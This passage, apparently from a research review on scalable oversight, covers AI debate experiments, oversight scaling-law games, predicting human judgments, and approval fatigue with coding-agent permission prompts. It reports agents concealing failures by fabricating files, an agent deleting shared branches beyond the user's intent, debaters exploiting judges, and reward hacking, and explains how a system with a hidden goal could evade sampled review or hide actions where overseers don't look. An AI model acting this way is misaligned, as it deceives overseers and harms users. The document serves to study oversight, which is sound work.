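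The study's method would be a weak defense against sabotage. It sends people only the sentences on which the AI's runs disagree, so a system with a hidden goal could avoid review by giving the same false verdict all 50 times. Sending people a random sample as well would give them some chance of catching this, provided they could recognize a false verdict.

Jain and colleagues raise the related difficulty that somebody has to know the right answers to calculate people's advantage. As AI raters approach the level of the experts who supply those answers, developers may no longer be able to tell whether h is still greater than a.

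### How debate is supposed to help a weaker judge

Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for situations in which no expert can supply the answer. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge reads the transcript and picks the winner. Developers reward the winner, so training pushes both systems toward whatever convinces the judge. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would make telling the truth the best strategy.

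Irving and Askell give the example of choosing a vacation. One debater recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point, but she can follow and check both. If the first debater has nothing to add, Bali wins. If the debaters are good at predicting which arguments would succeed, this short exchange is also evidence about all the longer ones they could have had.

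The method therefore depends heavily on the judge. A judge who changes her mind when shown her mistakes can reach conclusions she would never have reached alone, but one who accepts anything that flatters her opinions will reward debaters for more skillful flattery. Irving and Askell suspected that debate improves the verdicts of judges above some threshold of ability and worsens the verdicts of those below it. They called this only an intuition and did not know on which side of the threshold most people would fall.

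The judge must also be able to check something. If two debaters have seen the result of a coin flip and the judge hasn't, their arguments can't help her work out who is right. But she may not need to check much. In a game that Irving and Askell tried, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that was hidden from the judge. One told the truth about it and the other lied. They drew rectangles to show where they claimed to see an ear or a brick wall, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player could force the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller areas until revealing one pixel was enough to show who was right.

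The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could use a tactic that might not work against a machine. The judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is much harder for a person inventing a picture than for someone describing a real one.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

Most of the early experiments used hidden stories instead of hidden pictures. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role. Two debaters read a long fictional story and argued over a question about it. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the debate, and could make the debaters continue by accepting a small penalty. Because the story was fictional, she could not already know the answer.

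Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Consultancy roughly imitates RLHF, where one model is trained to win one rater's approval. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human debaters with language models. They recruited 30 people as judges and also tested models in that role. The judges again had no access to the stories, and transcripts could not exceed 900 words, so that neither method gave them more to read. Debate helped the human judges substantially. Weaker models also judged better when stronger ones debated, and optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. The last result is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues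 reported for a model that had no opponent.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, then tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and questions about images, as well as on texts hidden from the judge. Weaker models stood in for the human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. A better test is whether judges do better with debate than when they answer the question alone. They did when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results on the other tasks were mixed.

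### Human judges without a hidden text

Those mixed results came from model judges, so they don't show how human judges would do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people. They withheld no information from them, but asked about developments in science and technology that most people know little about. In one question, the judge had to decide whether the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had set a record of 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy or had never produced fusion at all. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

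The share of judges who chose the right answer rose from 41.3% before reading the debate to 57.6% afterward. With consultancy, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain.

After debate, the number of correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final score was not much better than chance. Someone who tossed a coin 92 times would get at least 53 heads about 9% of the time. The debate group also started below chance and had more room to improve than the consultancy group. The experiment shows that debate moved more people toward the truth than away from it, but it doesn't show that they could supervise an AI.

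Carro and colleagues got somewhat better results by pooling judges, one of the remedies that Irving and Askell had suggested. When they reanalyzed the data as votes by small groups, giving more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve the results further. The judges also had some idea of when they were right, as those who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about a quarter of the sample.

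Models did less well as judges, although they began with higher scores because they already knew many of the answers. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. On this account, Claude Sonnet 4 was too close to the debaters in capability, and Gemma was too weak to evaluate their arguments. But the gap was presumably largest for the people, who did benefit. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because people and models differ in more than capability.

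Gemma's result shows that a weak model can be a poor substitute for a person who knows even less about the subject. This matters for the plan to automate oversight, because if models had behaved like people, developers could have used them to test debate cheaply and then to replace human judges.

Other recent work uses debate to train models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses it to decide which answers a model should be rewarded for. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 experiments in which models trained through debate. One found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. The other found better accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit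 the judge's weaknesses, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

### What happens as the gap widens

None of these experiments measured how oversight changes as the overseen system pulls further ahead. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to do so by having language models of different strengths play against each other. One side, the Guard, tried to catch or contain the other, which they named Houdini. They rated the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard has a rating of G in a game and Houdini has a rating of H, the Guard's chance of winning is:

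P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard an even chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model also had a general rating, based on how often users of Chatbot Arena preferred its answers. A 400-point gap in general rating could correspond to a larger or smaller gap in a particular game. Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed when the general ratings differed by 400 points.

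| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hostile player in a group | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The rates fell further when the overseen system was stronger still. Debate's success rate of 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random, so the judge learned almost nothing from the debate. Elasky and colleagues describe this rate as the highest of the four games, but random play almost never wins the other three. More encouragingly, better judges won more often while better debaters did not, so an overseer that improved might keep up with very persuasive systems.

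These estimates assume the best available strategy, which can involve a chain of overseers. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Each step is easier than a single large jump, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each succeed independently 90% of the time, all three succeed only about 73% of the time.

The games were simple, and many of the hidden flaws in the programs would have been obvious to a person. Stronger attackers in Backdoor Code won more often because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. Models that pretend to escape in a story may also behave differently from models that are trying to escape. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the falling trend deserves more because it appeared in several games.

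No people took part here either. For HCI, the missing measurement is of the first step in the chain, where a person decides whether to trust the first model. A mistake there could carry through all the later checks, however well the models performed them.

### Not seeing the text and not understanding it

The debate results may not apply to superhuman systems. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that earlier experiments mainly used a difference in information to imitate a difference in capability. A judge who hasn't read a story could answer the question herself if she had the text. When a debater quotes a line, he gives her some of the missing information, which she understands immediately. An overseer of a superhuman system may have all the information and be unable to follow it, like the mathematicians who could not make sense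 of OpenAI's October manuscripts.

Removing the hidden text doesn't fully answer the objection. The judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment lacked knowledge of fusion research, but most could probably have settled the question with a search engine. Carro and colleagues accept that their questions were simple in structure and that harder ones would be a better test. The DeepMind raters could search the web. Almost all the evidence on human judges therefore concerns people who were short of information, time or practice, all of which better tools can supply.

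The closest thing to a test of judges' understanding was informal. Irving and Askell describe a debate between two experts, one honest and one lying, about whether two classes of computational problem are probably equal. The lay judge chose the liar because she had misunderstood the question. The honest expert didn't realize this, so never corrected her. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. An HCI researcher would recognize both the failure and the remedy, but one or two informal debates can't show how often the remedy works.

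Whether debate would work against a superhuman system depends on how the arguments are structured. In the photograph game, the judge never had to understand the whole picture, because every disagreement could be narrowed to a single pixel. If hard questions in science or engineering also break down into small steps that a person can check, a judge who can't follow the whole argument is in much the same position as one who hasn't seen the text. Better interfaces could then help her find the step that matters. But a liar might construct an argument with thousands of steps and one flaw that the honest debater can't locate. Theorists call these obfuscated arguments and have proposed debate rules to deal with them, though nobody has tested those rules on people.

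A direct experiment would give novices, students and experts questions from graduate mathematics or law, along with the complete source. Each judge would answer once alone and once with a debate. If debate helped the novices as much as the students, the difference between lacking information and lacking understanding would matter less than critics fear. If the novices gained nothing even with unlimited time and the chance to ask questions, better interface design would be unlikely to help them. Results from experiments that hid a story from the judges would then be weak evidence about people who oversee machines smarter than themselves.

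## Whether a system could predict human judgments instead of asking for them

Better displays and debates help only if developers ask people for their judgment. In a post about the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that developers will always have to ask people about human values. They argued that an AI may become better than people at checking facts, but that people are "definitionally more accurate" than any machine about values, because the values are theirs. They added that values keep changing, and that an AI was unlikely to work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

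Charlie Steiner disagreed in the comments on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. He wrote that people answer differently in different contexts, and that someone has to interpret their answers before using them to guide a decision. A person may even reject their own answer when asked whether it was right. Steiner also expected AI to become smart enough to predict how people will behave in new contexts, and any plan that relies on AI not understanding people would then fail.

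Sophie Bridgers, a cognitive scientist at DeepMind, replied for the authors. She agreed that people can misjudge what their own values imply, for example under time pressure, but claimed that an action can't count as aligned if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. She described how people might write a constitution, a set of principles for an AI to follow. Carefully chosen and trained people would discuss a series of questions, and the AI would turn their answers into draft principles and show how these would apply in different scenarios. People would then criticize the draft, and the AI could object if a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

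Steiner accepted that people are the source of information about human values. But he argued that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so an AI that is good at predicting physical systems can predict what the committee will say. The AI can then use the prediction as feedback, and if the prediction is accurate, the committee does not need to meet. Steiner thought a real meeting would also be more dangerous, because a system that depends on people's approval can manipulate them. He saw little hope in making people more consistent first, since their conclusions depend on things like what they happen to have read. He wanted AI to learn a notion of human values that would hold up despite this inconsistency.

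Bridgers said people would have to check whether an AI had learned such a notion. She accepted that they could do much less if it passed, but she wanted some checks to continue because values change and a system might behave differently once released. By the end, the two sides disagreed less about whether AI could predict people's judgments than about whether anyone should rely on those predictions without continuing to ask people.

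### Extrapolated volition and indirect normativity

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) made an earlier and more ambitious proposal than Steiner's committee. In its example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his volition is for B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence work out what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and then act where the results agreed. If people's extrapolated wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, an early system should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. Developers could check a prediction about Steiner's committee by holding the meeting, but they could not check a prediction about Yudkowsky's improved people in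 this way because those people will never exist.

Nick Bostrom made the general case in *Superintelligence* (2014), arguing that people may be mistaken about what they want or what is right, so giving a powerful system today's values would preserve today's mistakes. He proposed indirect normativity instead, which means specifying a way to find the right values and leaving part of the thinking to the AI. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. Bostrom also suggested a principle of epistemic deference, that people should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than theirs. This principle supports Steiner on a factual question such as what a committee would say, but it doesn't settle which committee to predict.

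### Who answers, and how someone asks

HCI researchers have long doubted that a machine can infer a person's intentions from a plan prepared in advance. In the 1980s, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a Xerox photocopier with a built-in help system, which inferred what users were trying to do from the few actions it could detect and displayed matching instructions. When users misunderstood an instruction or tried something else, the system often could not detect this. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), Suchman argued that plans help people orient themselves but don't determine what they do, because people work that out in response to circumstances as they act.

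Psychologists found something similar about preferences. In experiments from 1971 onward, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic later argued that people construct such preferences as they answer, using different considerations for different questions.

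None of this makes people unpredictable. Psychologists can predict that choosing and pricing will produce different answers, and a capable AI could presumably predict both answers for each person. But it would still need to know which one to act on. Steiner wrote his committee as a function of the time and the proposal. The evidence on constructed preferences suggests that the function needs more inputs:

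verdict = Committee(time, proposal, members, order of questions, information, rules of discussion)

A perfect predictor could supply the human judgment for every combination of inputs, but someone, or a rule that someone wrote, would still have to choose which combination to use.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives an example of how much the choice can matter. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Experiments in behavioral economics have produced such circular preferences. If a system offers her two toppings and then offers the winner against the third, she will choose the third, whichever pair came first.

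| First choice offered | She picks | Second choice offered | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onions or pineapple | Onions | Onions or mushrooms | Mushrooms |
| Pineapple or mushrooms | Pineapple | Pineapple or onions | Onions |
| Mushrooms or onions | Mushrooms | Mushrooms or pineapple | Pineapple |

The system could predict every answer correctly and still produce any result by choosing which question to ask first. Arbital suggests offering all three toppings at once, or working out what she would ask for if she learned that her preferences were circular. These are sensible ideas, but each is another way of asking, and Arbital acknowledges that the second might give different results depending on how someone explained the problem to her.

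Choosing whose wants to include raises the same difficulty. Arbital proposes including every living person but not animals or the dead, partly because people might agree on such a simple boundary. One commenter replied that others could argue for weighting people by their present influence, or for including everyone who has ever lived. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who cares about an abstract mathematical question. If people's wants depend so much on their society, the result may depend on which society the system starts from.

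Defenders of extrapolation have a good answer about catastrophes. The pizza eater doesn't want poison, however the questions are phrased, and almost any committee would vote against human extinction after almost any briefing. Arbital says that a system should act on wishes that agree in this way and leave people to choose their own toppings. The design choices therefore matter least for the outcomes that most worry safety researchers. They matter more for important, disputed decisions, such as how quickly to let machines take over most paid work. A different briefing could plausibly change the verdict on such a question, and a superhuman system might be able to carry out whichever verdict it got.

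### Simulations of a thousand people

Researchers have begun to test how well language models can predict particular people. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for money and repeated the main tests two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 receives some of this information about a person and predicts that person's answers to other questions. The table shows how often its predictions matched the participants' answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely used American survey.

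| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With demographic facts such as age, race and party, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always guessed the most common answer. Interviews and surveys helped a good deal, and the best result came fairly close to the participants' own consistency. Participants changed about one answer in five after only two weeks, so even with a perfect predictor, someone would have to specify which day's answer to predict.

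Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. On that scale, the best simulation here scores about 92%, while a baseline program that gave everybody the most common answer would score 75%. An earlier version of the study reported a ratio of 85%, and later papers often repeat that figure without the baseline.

The simulations did much worse on the economic games, in which people decide, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 with the interview and survey and 0.27 with demographics alone. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. Park and colleagues think the interviews may show what people say they value without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.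 This weakness is worrying for a system meant to act on people's values.

### Digital twins and new questions

A stricter test asks about things that the model's information doesn't cover. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulations, called digital twins, from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which covered subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and the sharing of news. For each question, they scored a twin by its distance from the real person's answer:

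score = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748 and simulations given only the demographic facts averaged 0.746, so the 500 answers added almost nothing to this score. The same language model with no information about the person averaged 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

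Correlation is a better measure of how well a twin captures what distinguishes one person from another. A model that predicts a middling answer for everyone may have a good average score, but its predictions won't rise and fall with people's actual answers. The twins' average correlation with their human counterparts was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic simulations. Peng and colleagues compare the twins' figure to the correlation between height and intelligence. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly concluded that low average error in predicting personality was not evidence of individual prediction, because many models stayed close to what is typical of the population.

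Park and colleagues got better results partly because many of their questions were closer to the material the model was given. They estimate that the interviews explicitly contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. They also used a very recent model. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so someone could run the newest models on the same questions to see how much of the difference comes from the model.

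A committee's verdict might be easier to predict than any one member's, since errors about individuals can cancel out. The twins' estimates of the average answer to a question were off by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is roughly the error expected from asking ten real people. Asking more people would reduce that error, but adding more twins would not if they all err in the same direction. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) correctly predicted the direction of differences in opinion between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model using only demographics.

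Some researchers already use simulated people for something like Steiner's committee. In *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), simulated adults with different skill levels evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. The researchers chose to compare people by skill, and a study organized by region or income might have highlighted different complaints.

Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, which people answer alone and quickly. Steiner's committee would hear arguments, and its members might persuade one another. A closer test would have an AI make a sealed prediction before several citizens' panels discussed the same proposal, with some panels briefed differently. If the panels agreed with one another but not with the AI, the AI would need to improve, and progress in AI would probably solve that problem. If the panels disagreed with one another, even a better AI would have no single verdict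 to predict.

### Checking the predictions

*Human in the counterfactual loop* proposes a compromise between asking every time and never asking. When a decision calls for human feedback, the system consults a person at random, say 0.001% of the time, and otherwise acts on its prediction of what the person would have said. Because the choice is unpredictable, the system has to make a serious prediction every time. A person who has to answer only a few questions can spend days on each one, unlike the evaluators who had three minutes to judge an argument. The essay also suggests testing whether an AI or a hurried person better predicts what people conclude after long deliberation. If the AI does, there is less reason to insist on the hurried person's approval.

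This arrangement would partly answer Bridgers's question about how anyone would know that the predictions were right, but it would usually miss rare errors. A system that made a million decisions would consult people about ten of them on average. If it predicted wrongly in 1,000 of the million cases, there would be only about a 1% chance that it consulted people about any of those. The essay *active learning for opaque predictors* considers a predictor that is right almost everywhere and wrong in a few strategically chosen situations. It proposes finding the questions on which plausible predictors disagree and asking people those first. This would catch far more errors than random selection would, if the developers had a second predictor that was right where the first was wrong.

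Prediction doesn't remove the danger of manipulation either, because an accurate prediction of a committee includes its weaknesses. Steiner is right that a system gains nothing by flattering real people if their answers have no effect on it. But a system searching for a proposal that the predicted committee would accept could try a million wordings and pick the one that best hid a serious drawback. To do the same to real people, it would have to ask them again and again, and they would probably notice. To prevent manipulation of the predicted committee, developers would have to limit the search or predict a committee that was much harder to fool. The second option brings back the question of how to choose and brief the committee's members.

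All of this assumes the system aims to follow the committee. *human in the counterfactual loop* acknowledges that every form of oversight requires the overseen system to cooperate. A system with a hidden goal could predict people's objections perfectly and use the predictions to avoid those objections.

### Predicted consent

Suppose the predictions were perfect and the system followed them. If a hospital's computer correctly predicted that a patient awake in the next room would agree to an operation, most people would still expect the surgeon to go in and ask her.

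Someone on Steiner's side can reply that people feel this way because they have only known unreliable predictors. When a patient is unconscious, her doctors and relatives try to work out what she would have wanted, and ignoring her wishes would show her less respect. Committees get tired and give in to their loudest members, so a good prediction of what they would decide after a month of careful thought may represent them better than the vote they have time for. A superhuman system would also make far more decisions than it could ask people about, so for most of them the alternative to predicting human approval is using no human judgment at all.

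The best reply is that consent is something a person does. A patient gives a surgeon permission by saying yes. A correct prediction that she would say yes doesn't give permission, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't put anyone in office. If asked, she might also request a different surgeon or take another day to decide. A perfect predictor would predict this too, but she would not have had the chance to do it. And if people form preferences partly by answering questions, a patient who is never asked may never form the preference the system predicts. Relatives decide for an unconscious patient because she can't decide for herself, and they stop when she wakes up.

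People could agree beforehand to let a system act on predictions of their judgments, much as they let an agent book flights. That would answer many of these objections if people could set limits and change their minds, but someone would first have to get their actual agreement. Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem. The attempt was supposed to end harmlessly if his system predicted that people would not want a machine to predict them. But this safeguard also relies on a prediction, so it would not satisfy anyone who denies that a prediction can count as permission.

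Yudkowsky thought that between people, Fred's disagreement is final once he has heard the argument, but he made an exception for extremely powerful systems. If Fred ignores a genie's warning and insists on a wish that will kill him, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between the genie granting the wish and shooting him. This is a strong reason not to treat a person's consent as always sufficient, but a much weaker reason to act without it. Yudkowsky wanted his system to be far more cautious about relying on predicted approval than on predicted objections.

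A system that followed perfect predictions of human judgments would prevent extinction, so the objection about consent matters little for the worst outcomes. It matters more for loss of control, which safety researchers also count as a catastrophe. If the system never asked people for their judgments, they would have lost control even if they would have approved of every decision. They would also have no way to correct the system if its predictions became worse.

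Arbital describes an arrangement that keeps a real person involved. Before a superintelligence acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes, a volunteer would look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", so that the developers would not be tempted to rewrite the result to suit themselves. The volunteer would have to recognize a disaster in a plan for humanity's whole future, drawn up by a system far more intelligent than she is. HCI researchers could study a small version of her task now by hiding a serious flaw in a long policy proposal, presenting the proposal in several ways and counting how many readers answer "stop".

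## People approving the actions of coding agents

Users of coding agents already answer "proceed" or "stop" many times a day. A coding agent searches and edits files, installs software and runs tests on its user's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes Claude Code's default setting until August 2026, in which the agent asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system).

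The person who answers is also trying to get her own work done. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that she has to check both the code and the actions the agent takes while producing it. The code stays in the project, where she or a colleague can read it later, but an action may leave no trace there, for example if the agent sends a confidential file to an outside server.

### One session

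Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a booking page that shows the wrong date. The agent asks to run the project's tests, and she reads the command and approves it. It then proposes a change to the function that formats dates, and she compares the old and new lines closely because this is the problem she wants solved. Over the next ten minutes she approves about thirty more requests, nearly all of them to change a line or run the tests again. Nothing goes wrong, and she starts answering messages between requests.

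A coding agent asks its user for permission to run "python3 setup.py". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives this command as an example of a prompt that looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script and read it to judge the request, but she approves it without doing so.

After the tests pass, she tells the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), meaning the ones on her laptop. The agent asks to delete every branch on her team's shared server whose name matches a certain pattern. The request arrives while she is opening the booking page to check the date. She approves it because she did ask for a cleanup, and her colleagues lose work.

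The session is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists a real incident similar to the session's last step, where an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches on a server. The developer in the example focused mostly on the edits related to her bug, which she could easily have reversed. The deletion was much harder to reverse, and it came when she was thinking about something else.

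Sometimes no single prompt reveals the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, an agent might read a file of salaries and, forty requests later, email a project summary that includes some of them. The user would have to remember the file to object to the email.

### Bainbridge's irony and situation awareness

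Bainbridge was writing about automated industrial plants. An operator who only watches the automatic controls loses practice and may not know what the plant has been doing for the past hour. When an alarm sounds, the operator has to work out what is happening before responding.

An operator has situation awareness, in Mica Endsley's standard account from 1995, when they perceive what is going on, understand what it means and anticipate what will happen next. The developer perceived a request to delete branches but didn't understand that it applied to the shared server, so she couldn't anticipate the harm to her colleagues. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats taking over from a failing system as the least demanding form of effective oversight, and even this requires situation awareness.

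The operators Bainbridge described often had too little to do, whereas people who use coding agents have to approve actions so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic and others call this approval fatigue. Fewer prompts would reduce fatigue, but they could leave users with even less idea of what the agent has been doing.

Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes the decisions because it makes them better than the operator, then checking them is an impossible task for the operator, however attentive he is.

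### How often users approve, and how experience changes it

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. However, when the agent presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. They may be reading the plans but approving the prompts without reading them. They may also have more reason to reject a plan, because even a harmless plan can take an approach they dislike.

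Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. These reports show that automatic approval has contributed to damage, but not how often it does so.

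Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. On its own, this increase looks like the decline that Mitchell and colleagues describe, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from a user's instruction until the agent stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

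The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, however, says that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They could even be interrupting less often per action. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions on average and experienced users' turns contain 20. New users would then interrupt once per 100 actions, and experienced users about once per 220. Interrupting also doesn't always mean the user has caught a mistake. In 32% of cases the user was adding missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

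Someone who interrupts an agent must be paying it some attention, so the figures can't be explained simply as a decline in attention. They don't show whether experienced users have become better or worse at recognizing a dangerous action.

Agents built by Anthropic's customers also had less human involvement on harder tasks. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. If so, more capable agents will probably get less step-by-step supervision, because people will give them longer tasks. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That is useful, but it depends on the agent recognizing its uncertainty and being disposed to seek an answer.

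In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see and review, such as changed files and logs, and were less sure what happened in the background. They adjusted their scrutiny to the importance of the task, its possible consequences, their trust in the agent and the time they had. This is sensible, but trust and time pressure can lead someone to check less even when an action is dangerous.

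### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that training on tired people's approvals could make this worse. The best evidence on the first claim is an experiment Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers.

The testers used a coding agent in an environment set up for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

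Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than real users. But low stakes are less likely to explain the drop within sessions, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

The rest of the loop has less support.

| Step in the loop | State of the evidence |
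|---|---|
| People pay less attention after many requests | Measured in Anthropic's experiment |
| People who aren't paying attention approve harmful actions | Measured in the same experiment, for one planted command per person |
| Long use of agents weakens the skills needed for oversight | Some evidence from other uses of AI and automation, but little from people approving actions |
| Developers treat approvals as a sign of success | Some evaluate agents by how often users disapprove; the extent of training on individual approvals is unclear |
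| Training on approvals makes agents' requests easier to approve | Conjecture for agents; chatbots provide a partial parallel |
| Easier requests weaken oversight further | Conjecture |

The evidence on skills includes a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from judging a shell command. The parallel with chatbots is closer, because the GPT-4o update showed that a model can become more flattering when a company gives more weight to users' approval. But an agent's permission prompt is often just a command, which leaves less room for flattery than a conversation, a plan or a progress report does. Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential".

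A smaller version of the loop can occur without retraining. Some researchers have built tools that use a user's past decisions to learn when to ask her again. If she approved earlier requests because she was tired, the tool would learn the wrong rule. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Long and Chilton describe a traveler who tells an agent to use her personal card "this time" because the company account is unavailable. The agent proposes the card again on later trips, she accepts for convenience, and soon she is routinely paying her employer's travel expenses up front.

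Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could put its worst actions there. They cite experiments in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files, but this doesn't show that the agents could predict what anyone would inspect. A system with a hidden goal could do much more with that ability, even if its overseer wasn't tired.

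### Replacing the person who approves

If developers can make agents reliably do what users want, it might not matter that the people approving the agents' actions get tired. Mitchell and colleagues doubt this will happen soon, and they argue that a perfect agent is unrealistic because different users have conflicting needs. They also object to relying on training from people's ratings, because people often prefer answers that make them less skeptical.

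Their reply is convincing about the agents people use now, but weaker against someone who expects agents to become good enough without being perfect. Because people's needs conflict, an agent will sometimes do something that somebody dislikes, but a person clicking "approve" for the fiftieth time might not prevent it.

Developers can instead have another AI system review each action and block the dangerous ones, which doesn't require the agent to be trustworthy. Anthropic tested this on the same 1,053 commands, and the automated review blocked 89% of them. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the company's individual and team plans have used automated review by default.

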